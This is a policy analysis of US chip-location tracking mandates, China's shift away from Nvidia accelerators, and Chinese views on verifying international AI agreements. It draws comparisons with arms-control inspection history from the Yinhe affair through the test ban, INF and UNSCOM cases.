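The best test of tracking's role in the shift is how Beijing treated products that could not be tracked or that nobody had proposed to track. In December 2025, Nvidia's location check was still an unreleased, optional update that customers would install themselves, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, TRT World reported. So when Beijing turned against the H20 and the 6000D, neither had a publicly known location function, though regulators could still have feared a hidden one.

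The order on state data centres covered foreign chips in general, including those of AMD and Intel, while the CAC's complaint had named only Nvidia. This suggests that Beijing had motives other than concern about tracking, but it is not decisive, because the Chip Security Act would also apply to AMD's advanced accelerators. Beijing's ban on the RTX 5090D V2 is clearer evidence, because that is a gaming card and the later House texts of the bill cover only chips for data centres.

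The timing in 2026 is even harder to reconcile with the tracking explanation. The Chip Security Act advanced in March and July, which should have made Beijing stricter if the prospect of tracking were driving Chinese purchases. Instead, Beijing told companies in July that they could buy some H200s, and it let the first deliveries in the following month. Beijing may have been more suspicious than before but needed the computing power too badly to act on that suspicion, in which case concern about tracking still did not decide the policy.

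Some evidence does point to security concerns, which could include tracking. The CAC, which had complained about tracking, also ordered companies to cancel the 6000D. Officials gave no reason for stopping the H200 in January, so security may have been a factor. In an April 2026 Global Times headline, a Chinese analyst attributed the lack of H200 sales to "US policy uncertainty, security concerns". None of this singles out tracking, but it means the stated reasons can't rule tracking out as a cause.

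### The other causes

China's policy of self-sufficiency explains more of its shift to domestic accelerators than any other cause. The policy predates the US tracking bills and is consistent with every later step, including the bans on products that no tracking bill covered. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to provide 86 per cent of the country's AI chips by 2030. Self-sufficiency explains the timing of particular steps less well, since Beijing could have refused the H20 in 2024 but did not.

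Improvements in Chinese chips help explain which products Beijing refused. The Chinese technology columnist Wang Xinxi argued in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, and that companies bought the H20 only for its faster memory and Nvidia's software. Beijing shut out the H20, the 6000D and the 5090D V2, which were all weakened versions of better chips. It gave partial approval for training to the H200, which can do things that Chinese chips still cannot. This is what you would expect if officials were protecting the part of the market that Huawei can serve. Concern about tracking would not explain why they treated the more powerful chip more leniently.

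American policy gave Chinese companies a reason of their own to switch. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government blocked the H20, allowed it again, delayed the licences and demanded 15 per cent of the revenue. It then allowed the H200 with a tariff and a cap, but Nvidia stopped shipping it. A company planning a data centre that takes two years to build would hesitate to depend on that supply, whether or not the chips could be tracked. The restrictions also removed Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market, which lowers its share even without a Chinese decision to switch.

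The timing of some of these events is consistent with trade bargaining. The US allowed H20 sales again in exchange for rare earths, the 6000D order followed the Mellanox accusation within days, and Chinese customs banned the gaming card while Trump was in Beijing. Lutnick's remarks may explain why officials acted against the H20 in August 2025. Neither explains why the shift continued through a truce and for more than a year after the remarks.

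Beijing would probably have discouraged the H20 within months of its return even if nobody in Congress had ever proposed tracking, because it had done so in 2024 and now had better domestic chips and Lutnick's remarks to react to. The cancellation of the 6000D, the order on state data centres and the limits on the H200 would probably have happened as well. The tracking proposals gave regulators a public argument against the H20 and may have brought its refusal forward by weeks or months. That is a small contribution, perhaps a tenth at most, to Nvidia's fall from roughly 64 to 34 per cent of shipments in a year. This estimate is a judgement, and it would need revising if Chinese officials were shown to have rejected the H200 over tracking.

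## What China has said about verifying AI agreements

Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected hardware verification, before or after the tracking dispute began in July 2025. Some Chinese scholars, a few of them in recent months, have argued for verifying AI agreements, provided that both sides design the checks. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to resume talks on AI and kept meeting while the Chip Security Act advanced, but no published agenda for those talks mentions verification.

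### Official documents

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, appeared on 26 July 2025, five days before the CAC summoned Nvidia. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, the plan came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened. Most of its 13 points are about spreading the benefits of AI through shared infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for developing countries.

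The point on safety calls for risk testing, shared information about threats, and joint work on emergency response. It also suggests "traceability management systems", but these would trace AI services to prevent misuse, not to locate chips. Another point proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. This would require some confidence in foreign testers, but countries would mostly be accepting each other's results rather than checking them. The plan mentions chips only to promote low-power ones. It does not cover chip tracking, chip controls, inspections or verifying compliance with limits, and it proposes no limits on AI development that would need verifying.

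China's priorities are a likelier explanation for this silence than the Chip Security Act, which was already two months old when the plan came out. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that Chinese leaders were concerned about AI safety but more immediately wanted AI to stimulate economic growth. The summons cannot explain the silence, because it came after the plan.

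Official documents from the following year have a similar emphasis. China's planning commission and other departments issued a new action plan on 17 July 2026, with measures on data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the CAC also updated its AI safety framework, which stresses the need to watch for AI progress that outruns people's ability to control it. The CAC, which accused Nvidia of tracking, therefore seems to take the loss of control over AI seriously.

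Chinese officials had not publicly backed verification before July 2025, so there was no visible support that the mandate could have reduced. If they had backed it and then dropped it, that would be good evidence for the claim that chip tracking put them off. The closest any diplomat seems to have come to backing it was in May 2026, when Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", without saying whether each country would check itself or the other.

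### Chinese scientists before July 2025

Scientists went further than officials. Senior Chinese and Western researchers publish joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in 2024, proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself autonomously, among other limits.

Later that year, IDAIS met in Venice to consider how to enforce such limits. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers show their own governments that their systems would stay within those limits. An international body could eventually set standards for verification and use verification to check how each country enforced the rules. Countries that failed to comply might lose access to markets.

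Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed both statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A prominent Chinese scientist was therefore willing to endorse international checks on what China does at home. But he signed as an individual, and endorsing verification in general does not necessarily mean accepting a particular device in a Chinese data centre.

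The group met again in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 to discuss AI systems that do not follow human intentions, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. That meeting ended six days before the summons, so none of these statements can show whether the dispute with Nvidia changed the signatories' views.

### Chinese scholars since the dispute

The clearest Chinese argument for verification came more than a year into the dispute. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating (Dong, 2026). Dong points out that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

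Dong proposes a similar approach for AI. A model's most dangerous abilities would have to be rigorously evaluated before its release, preferably through repeatable tests run by third parties. Once the model was in use, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Outsiders could then use cryptography to verify facts about those records without seeing the model or its data. Dong concludes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and that even strategic rivals will have to agree on how to test and monitor the most capable systems.

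This is close to joint verification as defined here, though Dong discusses models rather than chips. Verifying models is hard to separate from verifying chips in practice, because a record of which model ran is convincing only if the operator cannot forge it. The obvious way to ensure this is attestation by the chip, which again raises the question of who else holds the key.

Dong distrusts American control of the standards. US institutions decide which models count as dangerous, using criteria written for American products, and Dong thinks safety terms have given export controls "a respectable name". The article never mentions chip tracking, so it offers little evidence that the mandate caused this distrust.

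Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set a similar condition in May 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she wrote that China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US", but she supported reciprocal exchanges on testing methods and safety incidents. She also wanted to limit cooperation to a few high-risk areas and warned against treating cloud services and civilian AI as security matters. These limits could be a problem even for a jointly controlled system, because inspectors looking for a forbidden training run might need to monitor data centres that mostly do civilian work.

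Other scholars prefer measures that would need little or no verification. Xiao Qian, Dong's colleague at Tsinghua, considers a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and suggests joint exercises, exchanges on safety testing, and a way to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants the two countries to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems. Concordia AI stresses that such views are not government policy, although they help shape the debate in China.

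On 24 November 2026, eight days after the US restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how to turn an agreement's goals into claims that can be checked, and covers oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The last, judging by its name, would include checks on chips or data centres. The researchers, who include the Chinese cyber-policy scholar Lu Chuanying, also want research on verification that both countries can trust. They caution that some mechanisms are much less mature than others, and that officials and companies in both countries would still have to find arrangements they could accept.

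Chinese scholars can evidently still discuss verification despite Chinese hostility to American tracking. Their main condition is joint design, which suggests that they object more to American control than to verification itself. Their views are weak evidence of the government's position, because scholars who write for foreign readers or join international projects are probably more open to cooperation than the Ministry of State Security, which would have a say in whether foreign devices entered Chinese data centres.

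Engineering work would be better evidence of what China could accept, because a laboratory that had built a way to meter Ascend chips would have a method to propose in a negotiation. Foreign policy essays wouldn't usually describe such work, so its absence from them doesn't show whether it exists. Chinese engineers also use the word "verifiability" in another sense. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) quotes the computer scientist He Jifeng, who recommends verifiability along with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified. He wants developers to build trustworthy systems, and is not discussing how one country would check another.

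### The talks of 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. China sent foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Later that year, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but they then held no formal discussions of AI risks until 2026.

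When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. China agreed to the dialogue and publicised it even though the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act seven weeks before the summit.

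Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Both governments would have reason to want this even if they did not trust each other at all.

The leaders met again in Washington in September. The White House announced that the two countries would hold the dialogue by November and create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same results but kept the term "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

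The incident channel was not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The governments had not said what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

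On 10 November Bessent set out the agenda for the next summit, in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would cover misuse of AI. None of them mentioned verification, inspections or chips that report on themselves.

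Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day new US chip restrictions took effect and three days after Washington announced them. The Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. It promised more cooperation on AI and quoted Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the summit included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

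Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Negotiators cannot design checks for these safeguards until someone defines them.

### What the talks do and don't test

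The dispute over tracking probably did not cause a general breakdown in cooperation on AI, since Beijing agreed to a dialogue in May, an incident channel in September and a further promise of cooperation in November. But Beijing could agree to these without trusting US hardware, because it had other reasons to keep talking. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warm welcome for Trump as a way to stop the dispute over chips from getting worse.

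Setbacks are just as hard to attribute to tracking. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had become less likely since the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips. She explained that Beijing could see infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to, but she did not mention location checks.

The talks do not show whether China would accept hardware verification, because the United States apparently has not offered it. An alert channel relies on each country to report its own incidents, and a meeting to exchange testing methods relies on each to describe its methods honestly. Location verification would add little even to the agreement on military decisions, since a chip's location does not show whether an officer approved a strike.

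The incident channel could eventually create a need for better evidence. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that AI agents had broken into its infrastructure by accident. The country responsible could make that claim in a phone call, but to support it, the country might have to share records that it could not have forged, like the ones Dong describes. China's response to a proposal for such records would be much better evidence about carry-over than its willingness to attend summits.

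### Opposition to slowing AI

Beijing also doesn't want to slow its AI development, which gives it a reason to refuse some agreements no matter who runs the checks.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not say what China would do if American companies slowed down, so his response was not quite a refusal. The ministry went further in remarks that RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ* relays from NBC News. It called AI development a trend that nobody can stop and said countries should work together on the risks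 instead of holding the technology back.

An editorial in the state-run Global Times was more hostile, claiming that Amodei really wanted to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An editorial is weaker evidence than a ministry statement, but this one expresses suspicion of the limit itself, which even a perfectly neutral way of verifying a slowdown would not address.

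Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. As an adviser, Gao does not speak for the government, but his view matches the foreign ministry's.

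If China would reject a cap on training runs no matter who verified it, the strong form of the claim fails for that kind of agreement. The United States is not offering such a cap either. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

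China's opposition to slowing down AI development would not rule out a narrower agreement. It could agree to ban AI systems that improve themselves without human control, as the IDAIS scientists proposed, and still develop the rest of its AI industry as fast as it liked. Inspectors would still need some way to find out what large data centres were computing, so distrust of American chip functions could affect whether China accepted such an agreement.

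## Whether suspicion of US inspection blocked earlier agreements

Arms control history offers indirect evidence on whether distrust of American tracking would carry over to a shared verification system. China and the Soviet Union suspected the United States of spying or bad faith, but eventually agreed to inspections. Iraq, which had similar suspicions, had inspections imposed on it, and American spying helped to discredit them.

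### The Yinhe and the chemical weapons treaty

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence agencies claimed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking two ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US Navy ships and aircraft followed it around the Persian Gulf for nearly a month. Chinese and Saudi officials then searched it with help from American experts and found neither chemical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*.

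China demanded a public apology and $13 million. The State Department called the affair "unfortunate" but did not formally apologise. The Chinese government accused the United States of behaving like a "self-styled world cop" and, in a statement quoted in the Roanoke Times' *China Rebukes U.S. Error*, of "hegemonism and power politics". Chinese officials also suggested that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about China sending missile parts to Pakistan, a claim over which Washington had imposed trade sanctions. The mistake therefore quickly led to distrust of another American accusation, although China had an obvious interest in encouraging that distrust.

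Chinese media later claimed that the United States had cut off the ship's satellite positioning, and gave this as a reason for building BeiDou, China's own navigation system. The argument for domestic accelerators is similar. But self-reliance in technology did not stop China from joining a treaty with intrusive inspections.

The treaty was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997. Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical sites, and a member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice "challenge inspection". Less than four years after a false American accusation about chemical weapons, China joined a treaty under which the United States could make a similar accusation and request an inspection.

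This is good evidence that a bitter dispute over American accusations need not stop China from accepting inspections on the same subject. It is weaker evidence of how much the dispute mattered, because China had other reasons to ratify. China had signed the convention in January 1993, before the affair, and backing out would have looked bad for a country that had just protested its innocence. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so China's chemical industry had a reason to want membership.

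The Yinhe affair was also a poor argument against inspection, since the search had cleared China. A government that expects false accusations can benefit from inspectors whom other countries believe. The affair did give Beijing a reason to distrust American intelligence, and Beijing raised that objection in its next big negotiation.

### China in the test ban negotiations

Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994, four months after the search of the Yinhe. All the negotiators agreed that a worldwide network of sensors should detect explosions. It was harder to agree on what evidence would justify sending inspectors to a suspected test site and how many countries would have to approve.

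In the test ban talks, the United States wanted to allow evidence of any kind, including from "national technical means", such as a country's own spy satellites. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude such evidence, and both said they had been victims of false American intelligence, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009). Johnson, a test ban campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, does not say which incident China meant, but it was very probably the Yinhe. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, complained of a "self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'", which is close to what his government had said in 1993.

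This is the clearest case of carry-over in this history, because resentment of something the United States had done alone affected what China demanded from a multilateral treaty. China still wanted more technical monitoring, and proposed an internationally funded network of satellites and about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites would cost too much, and experts doubted that the sensors could reliably tell a bomb from lightning. Johnson does not give China's motive, but satellites owned by all the members would have made the treaty less dependent on American ones.

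Neither side gave way easily. In September 1995 China repeated that it would not accept inspections triggered by national intelligence. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said that excluding such intelligence would be a "treaty-breaker" for his government. The United States pointed to Iraq, whose well-developed nuclear programme was discovered only in 1991, as proof that international monitoring could miss things.

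In June 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed that countries could use their own evidence if it was consistent with "generally recognised principles of international law". Negotiators understood this condition to rule out espionage. China was not fully satisfied but accepted the proposal, so the US could in principle use satellite pictures to help get inspectors sent to China.

China did better on the voting rule. Ramaker's draft let a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council approve an inspection. Sha argued that sending inspectors was a matter of substance and should require at least two thirds. The treaty already set that threshold for substantive decisions by its Conference of all members when they could not reach consensus, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Testing* (2026). Sha said China would not sign without a change.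 He and the Americans then negotiated directly and settled on 30 votes, halfway between the two positions.

| Rule | Votes needed | Members that could block an inspection by withholding support | Votes needed from other regions if all 17 Western and Eastern European group members agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, in the chairman's draft | 26 | 26 | 9 |
| Final treaty | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| Two thirds, as China first wanted | 34 | 18 | 17 |

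Of the 17 seats in the last column, ten go to North America and Western Europe and seven to Eastern Europe. China feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it. The final rule requires Washington to find four more supporters than the draft did, which makes an inspection harder to start but does not give China a veto.

China wanted up to three days of compulsory consultation and then up to three weeks to consider an inspection request and prepare, but the treaty requires inspectors to arrive within a week of the request. The inspected country may protect sensitive facilities unrelated to testing, and a country that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the inspection.

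China would probably have asked for many of the same protections even if American intelligence had never made its mistake about the Yinhe, because any country with secret weapons facilities has reasons to limit inspections. Israel, an American ally, also wanted slower and more restricted inspections, because it feared that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. Russia wanted to protect secret sites too.

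*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report published by Stanford University that is sympathetic to Beijing, lists the possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm near the end of the talks. The other was China's demand that every country able to test nuclear weapons join before the treaty took full legal force, which has proved far more damaging to the treaty. Several of the required countries, including China and the United States, have never ratified it, so no country has yet had to admit its inspectors. China agreed to inspections by signing the treaty, but that is weaker evidence of acceptance than inspections on its territory would be.

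### The Soviet reversal

Soviet leaders had long called on-site inspection a cover for espionage. According to Johnson, failure to agree on intrusive inspections prevented a ban on underground tests under Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. The 1963 treaty therefore left underground testing legal, and a ban on all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996.

Soviet suspicion of inspection is the best historical support for the view that suspicion can prevent an agreement. But the Soviet Union was a closed country that distrusted foreign inspectors in general, and its suspicion did not begin with any single American measure like the chip tracking mandate. American tactics also contributed to the later deadlock. The Reagan administration called for intrusive inspections partly to undercut Soviet disarmament proposals and put Moscow on the defensive.

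The Soviet position changed abruptly in 1987, during negotiations on the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. In March the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place". To the Americans' surprise, the Soviets accepted, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks. In April the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more comprehensive system than the United States was prepared to adopt.

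The breakthrough on inspections came during a spy scandal, while the grounds for suspicion remained. That spring, Americans were in an uproar over claims that Marine guards at the US embassy in Moscow had helped Soviet spies, and the Senate urged Shultz to cancel his trip. The claims turned out to rest on false confessions that investigators had coerced from the guards.

Gorbachev's reasons for wanting a treaty had come to outweigh the old objection. The American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets very quickly, so the Soviet military largely supported removing them. In a February 1987 memo, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying the issue to other arms talks. Yakovlev argued that only a major initiative would bring the weakened Reagan administration to an agreement before it left office, and that the initiative would also offset bad publicity from the return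 of Soviet nuclear testing. The memo explains why Moscow was in a hurry, but it concerned the negotiating package rather than inspections, so it doesn't explain why Moscow went so far on verification.

The INF Treaty also gave Moscow the same inspection rights as Washington, allowing each country up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years. Soviet inspectors first used this right at an American air base near Frankfurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*. The reference article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports more than 230 on-site inspections in the first year. Moscow accepted inspectors even though it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States (1,846 to 846).

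Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust and made further arms control possible. If he was right, the two governments did not need to trust each other before accepting inspections, and accepting them helped create trust.

In 1984 Vice President George Bush proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the chemical weapons treaty. When Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he could agree, American officials began to argue among themselves, and in 1991 the United States proposed a much weaker procedure. China gave the weaker procedure guarded approval, while Canada, France and Germany were among those who objected.

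Some people told Johnson that the original proposal was insincere, made in the belief that Moscow would refuse. Another explanation is that American intelligence agencies, the military and chemical companies took the idea seriously only once it might apply to them. Australia and Britain eventually worked out a compromise that allowed short-notice inspections and protected unrelated secrets. A shared system for AI would also have to cover American data centres, which might make Washington less keen on verification.

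### American spying through inspections in Iraq

Iraq is the only one of these cases where the United States reportedly hid a function inside verification equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected and monitored Iraq to make sure it gave up its banned weapons. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years without the commission's knowledge.

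In 1996, American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The White House and State Department declined to comment on the report. The cameras had a known, legitimate purpose, and inspecting the pictures would not have revealed the antennas. Chinese officials say they fear something very similar from American chips.

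The Clinton administration did confirm a separate operation to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services, which UNSCOM's inspectors had requested. It gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest to itself. Press reports claimed that the intercepts helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

These reports came out too late to explain why inspections stopped. Iraq banned weapons inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, while the main reports appeared in January and March 1999, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* and Springer. Iraq may have known or guessed about the spying earlier, but it also wanted sanctions lifted and was hiding information about its weapons programmes. The reports did make it much harder to bring UNSCOM back. UN Secretary-General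 Kofi Annan and two heads of UNSCOM worried that they would also make future agreements harder to verify.

In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced the inspectorate UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. UNSCOM had relied partly on experts lent by governments, but *UN Resolution 1284* called for UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants from as many regions as possible. The UN Charter bars such staff from taking instructions from any government.

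Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that governments could give intelligence to a single specialist, but UNMOVIC would give them nothing in return. He said he would throw out anyone he found also working for another agency.

The Council adopted the plan by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations (1999). Blix did not think the abstentions meant those countries rejected inspections. He said all the Council's members agreed that inspectors should have immediate and unrestricted access. This suggests that China could still support intrusive checks, at least on another country, after the spying became public.

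The redesign made inspections more acceptable to the Security Council, but it did not persuade Iraq, which had shown no sign of letting UNMOVIC in when Blix gave the interview in June 2000. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, and it took a US threat to invade to get them in. The new rules also dealt mainly with people and information, so a hidden antenna could have gone undetected unless someone independent had also taken the equipment apart.

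### Prevention, delay or different terms

In China's two treaties, suspicion mostly affected the terms. China asked for limits on American intelligence and a higher voting threshold, got part of what it wanted, and signed. This fits the weak form of the claim about chip tracking, that it leads Beijing to demand more before agreeing. Chinese scholars now ask for something similar when they write that AI verification must be jointly designed.

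There is less support for the strong form of the claim, that resentment of a unilateral American act would stop China from accepting an agreement it would otherwise have accepted. This did not happen in either of the Chinese cases. The Soviet Union refused inspections for decades, but it did so out of a broader distrust that an extra American measure could hardly have created. If China refused out of similar distrust, the mandate would not be the cause.

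The length of the Soviet refusal matters for AI because distrust alone might delay a deal until it is too late. Ansari estimates that the period in which on-chip metering could be developed and still be useful lasts less than a decade. China's dispute over test ban inspections took about two and a half years to settle, which would fit within that period, but a delay like the one between 1963 and 1996 would not.

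Both governments also badly wanted something from the agreements they accepted. The Soviet Union wanted American missiles out of Europe. China, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, wanted a peaceful setting for economic growth and to keep up with the general move towards arms reduction. Beijing may not want a limit on AI nearly as much, in which case less distrust could be enough to make it refuse.

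Three cases are also far too few to establish a general rule. If suspicion blocked half of all possible agreements, three chosen at random would still all succeed one time in eight. These three were not chosen at random. Successful treaties leave archives and inspection records, while a proposal that a government never made because it expected a refusal may leave no record. The history of arms control therefore makes suspicion look easier to overcome than it is.

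The largest difference is what the inspected country has to let in. Inspectors have a defined task, work under their hosts' supervision and then leave. If they get too close to an unrelated secret, the hosts can cover it up or keep a door shut. An on-chip mechanism stays in a commercial product for as long as the owner uses it, and nobody can supervise it the way hosts supervise inspectors.

Countries have also sometimes accepted foreign or shared equipment, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. China hosts stations in the test ban treaty's monitoring network, including one at Kunming that detects very low-frequency sound waves. The first formal step towards certifying the stations came only in 2013, according to the CTBTO, which runs the network. But Global Times (2025) reported that a Chinese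 official was still citing work on the stations as proof of China's support for the treaty.

Those stations show that China can tolerate equipment on its territory that sends data to an international body. But they are separate, single-purpose instruments that no Chinese company depends on to run its business, so they are a better precedent for off-chip devices in data centres than for functions inside the chips. The closest precedent for a hidden function in a chip is the camera equipment in Iraq, which a Chinese official could reasonably cite as a reason to refuse any device that Chinese engineers had not been allowed to take apart.

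## The argument that a tested mechanism must come first

The main obstacle to an AI agreement may be the lack of a working way to verify one, rather than Chinese distrust. On this view, governments won't stake their security on an untested device, and building and testing one takes years. Chipmakers will do that work only if a law or a very large market makes it worthwhile. The chip tracking mandate would give them a reason to start, so it would make a later agreement more likely even if Beijing resents the mandate now.

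No single advocate seems to defend the whole argument. Avellar and Grunewald come closest when they call export controls "an opportunity to test the mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements". Much of the rest of the argument comes from researchers who want verification technology but do not propose that one country impose it on others.

### Whether governments need proof before they sign

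Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe an "assurance dilemma" in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), in which two rivals would both gain from a deal but neither can tell whether the other will keep it. They cite an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *Verification for International AI Governance* compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma and warns that without verification, states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want.

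An agreement therefore needs verification, but not necessarily a new device. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, and that more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. The two sides could begin with inspectors and add devices later. Either government might find inspectors too intrusive, though, so a working device would still give negotiators more options.

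Governments have also observed limits that they said they could not verify. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nixon administration considered its monitoring good enough, but the Reagan administration did not. Both countries still said they were complying throughout the 14 years before ratification. How much proof each administration demanded seems to have depended partly on how much it wanted the limit.

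### How long the devices would take

Published estimates vary widely between mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check, using keys already in Nvidia's chips | Six months to about a year | IAPS, cited by Transformer; Avellar and Grunewald |
| Major change to a chip's architecture | Two to three years | Transformer |
| One type of flexible guarantee processor, added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
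| Full on-chip metering | 18 months to four years, then four more to spread | Ansari |
| Verified rules on what data centres compute | Within five years of serious effort | *Verification for International AI Governance* |

Most of these figures are rough judgements by people who favour the technology, but they still support the premise that verification takes years. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the approaches they studied to need years of research first, and they list flexible guarantee processors and mutually trusted data centres among the projects that must start early.

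But the mandate would mainly speed up location checks, which are already the quickest item in the table. If Washington and Beijing came close to a deal, Nvidia could probably have a location check running within about a year, with or without an earlier mandate. The mandate doesn't require most of the mechanisms that take longest. The June 2026 text even excludes location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so it is unlikely to fund new secure chips.

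The text does order a study of tamper protection, which almost any on-chip device for verifying a treaty would need. That study may help a future agreement more than the tracking would, but Commerce would not begin its yearly reviews until 2028.

### Who would pay for the work

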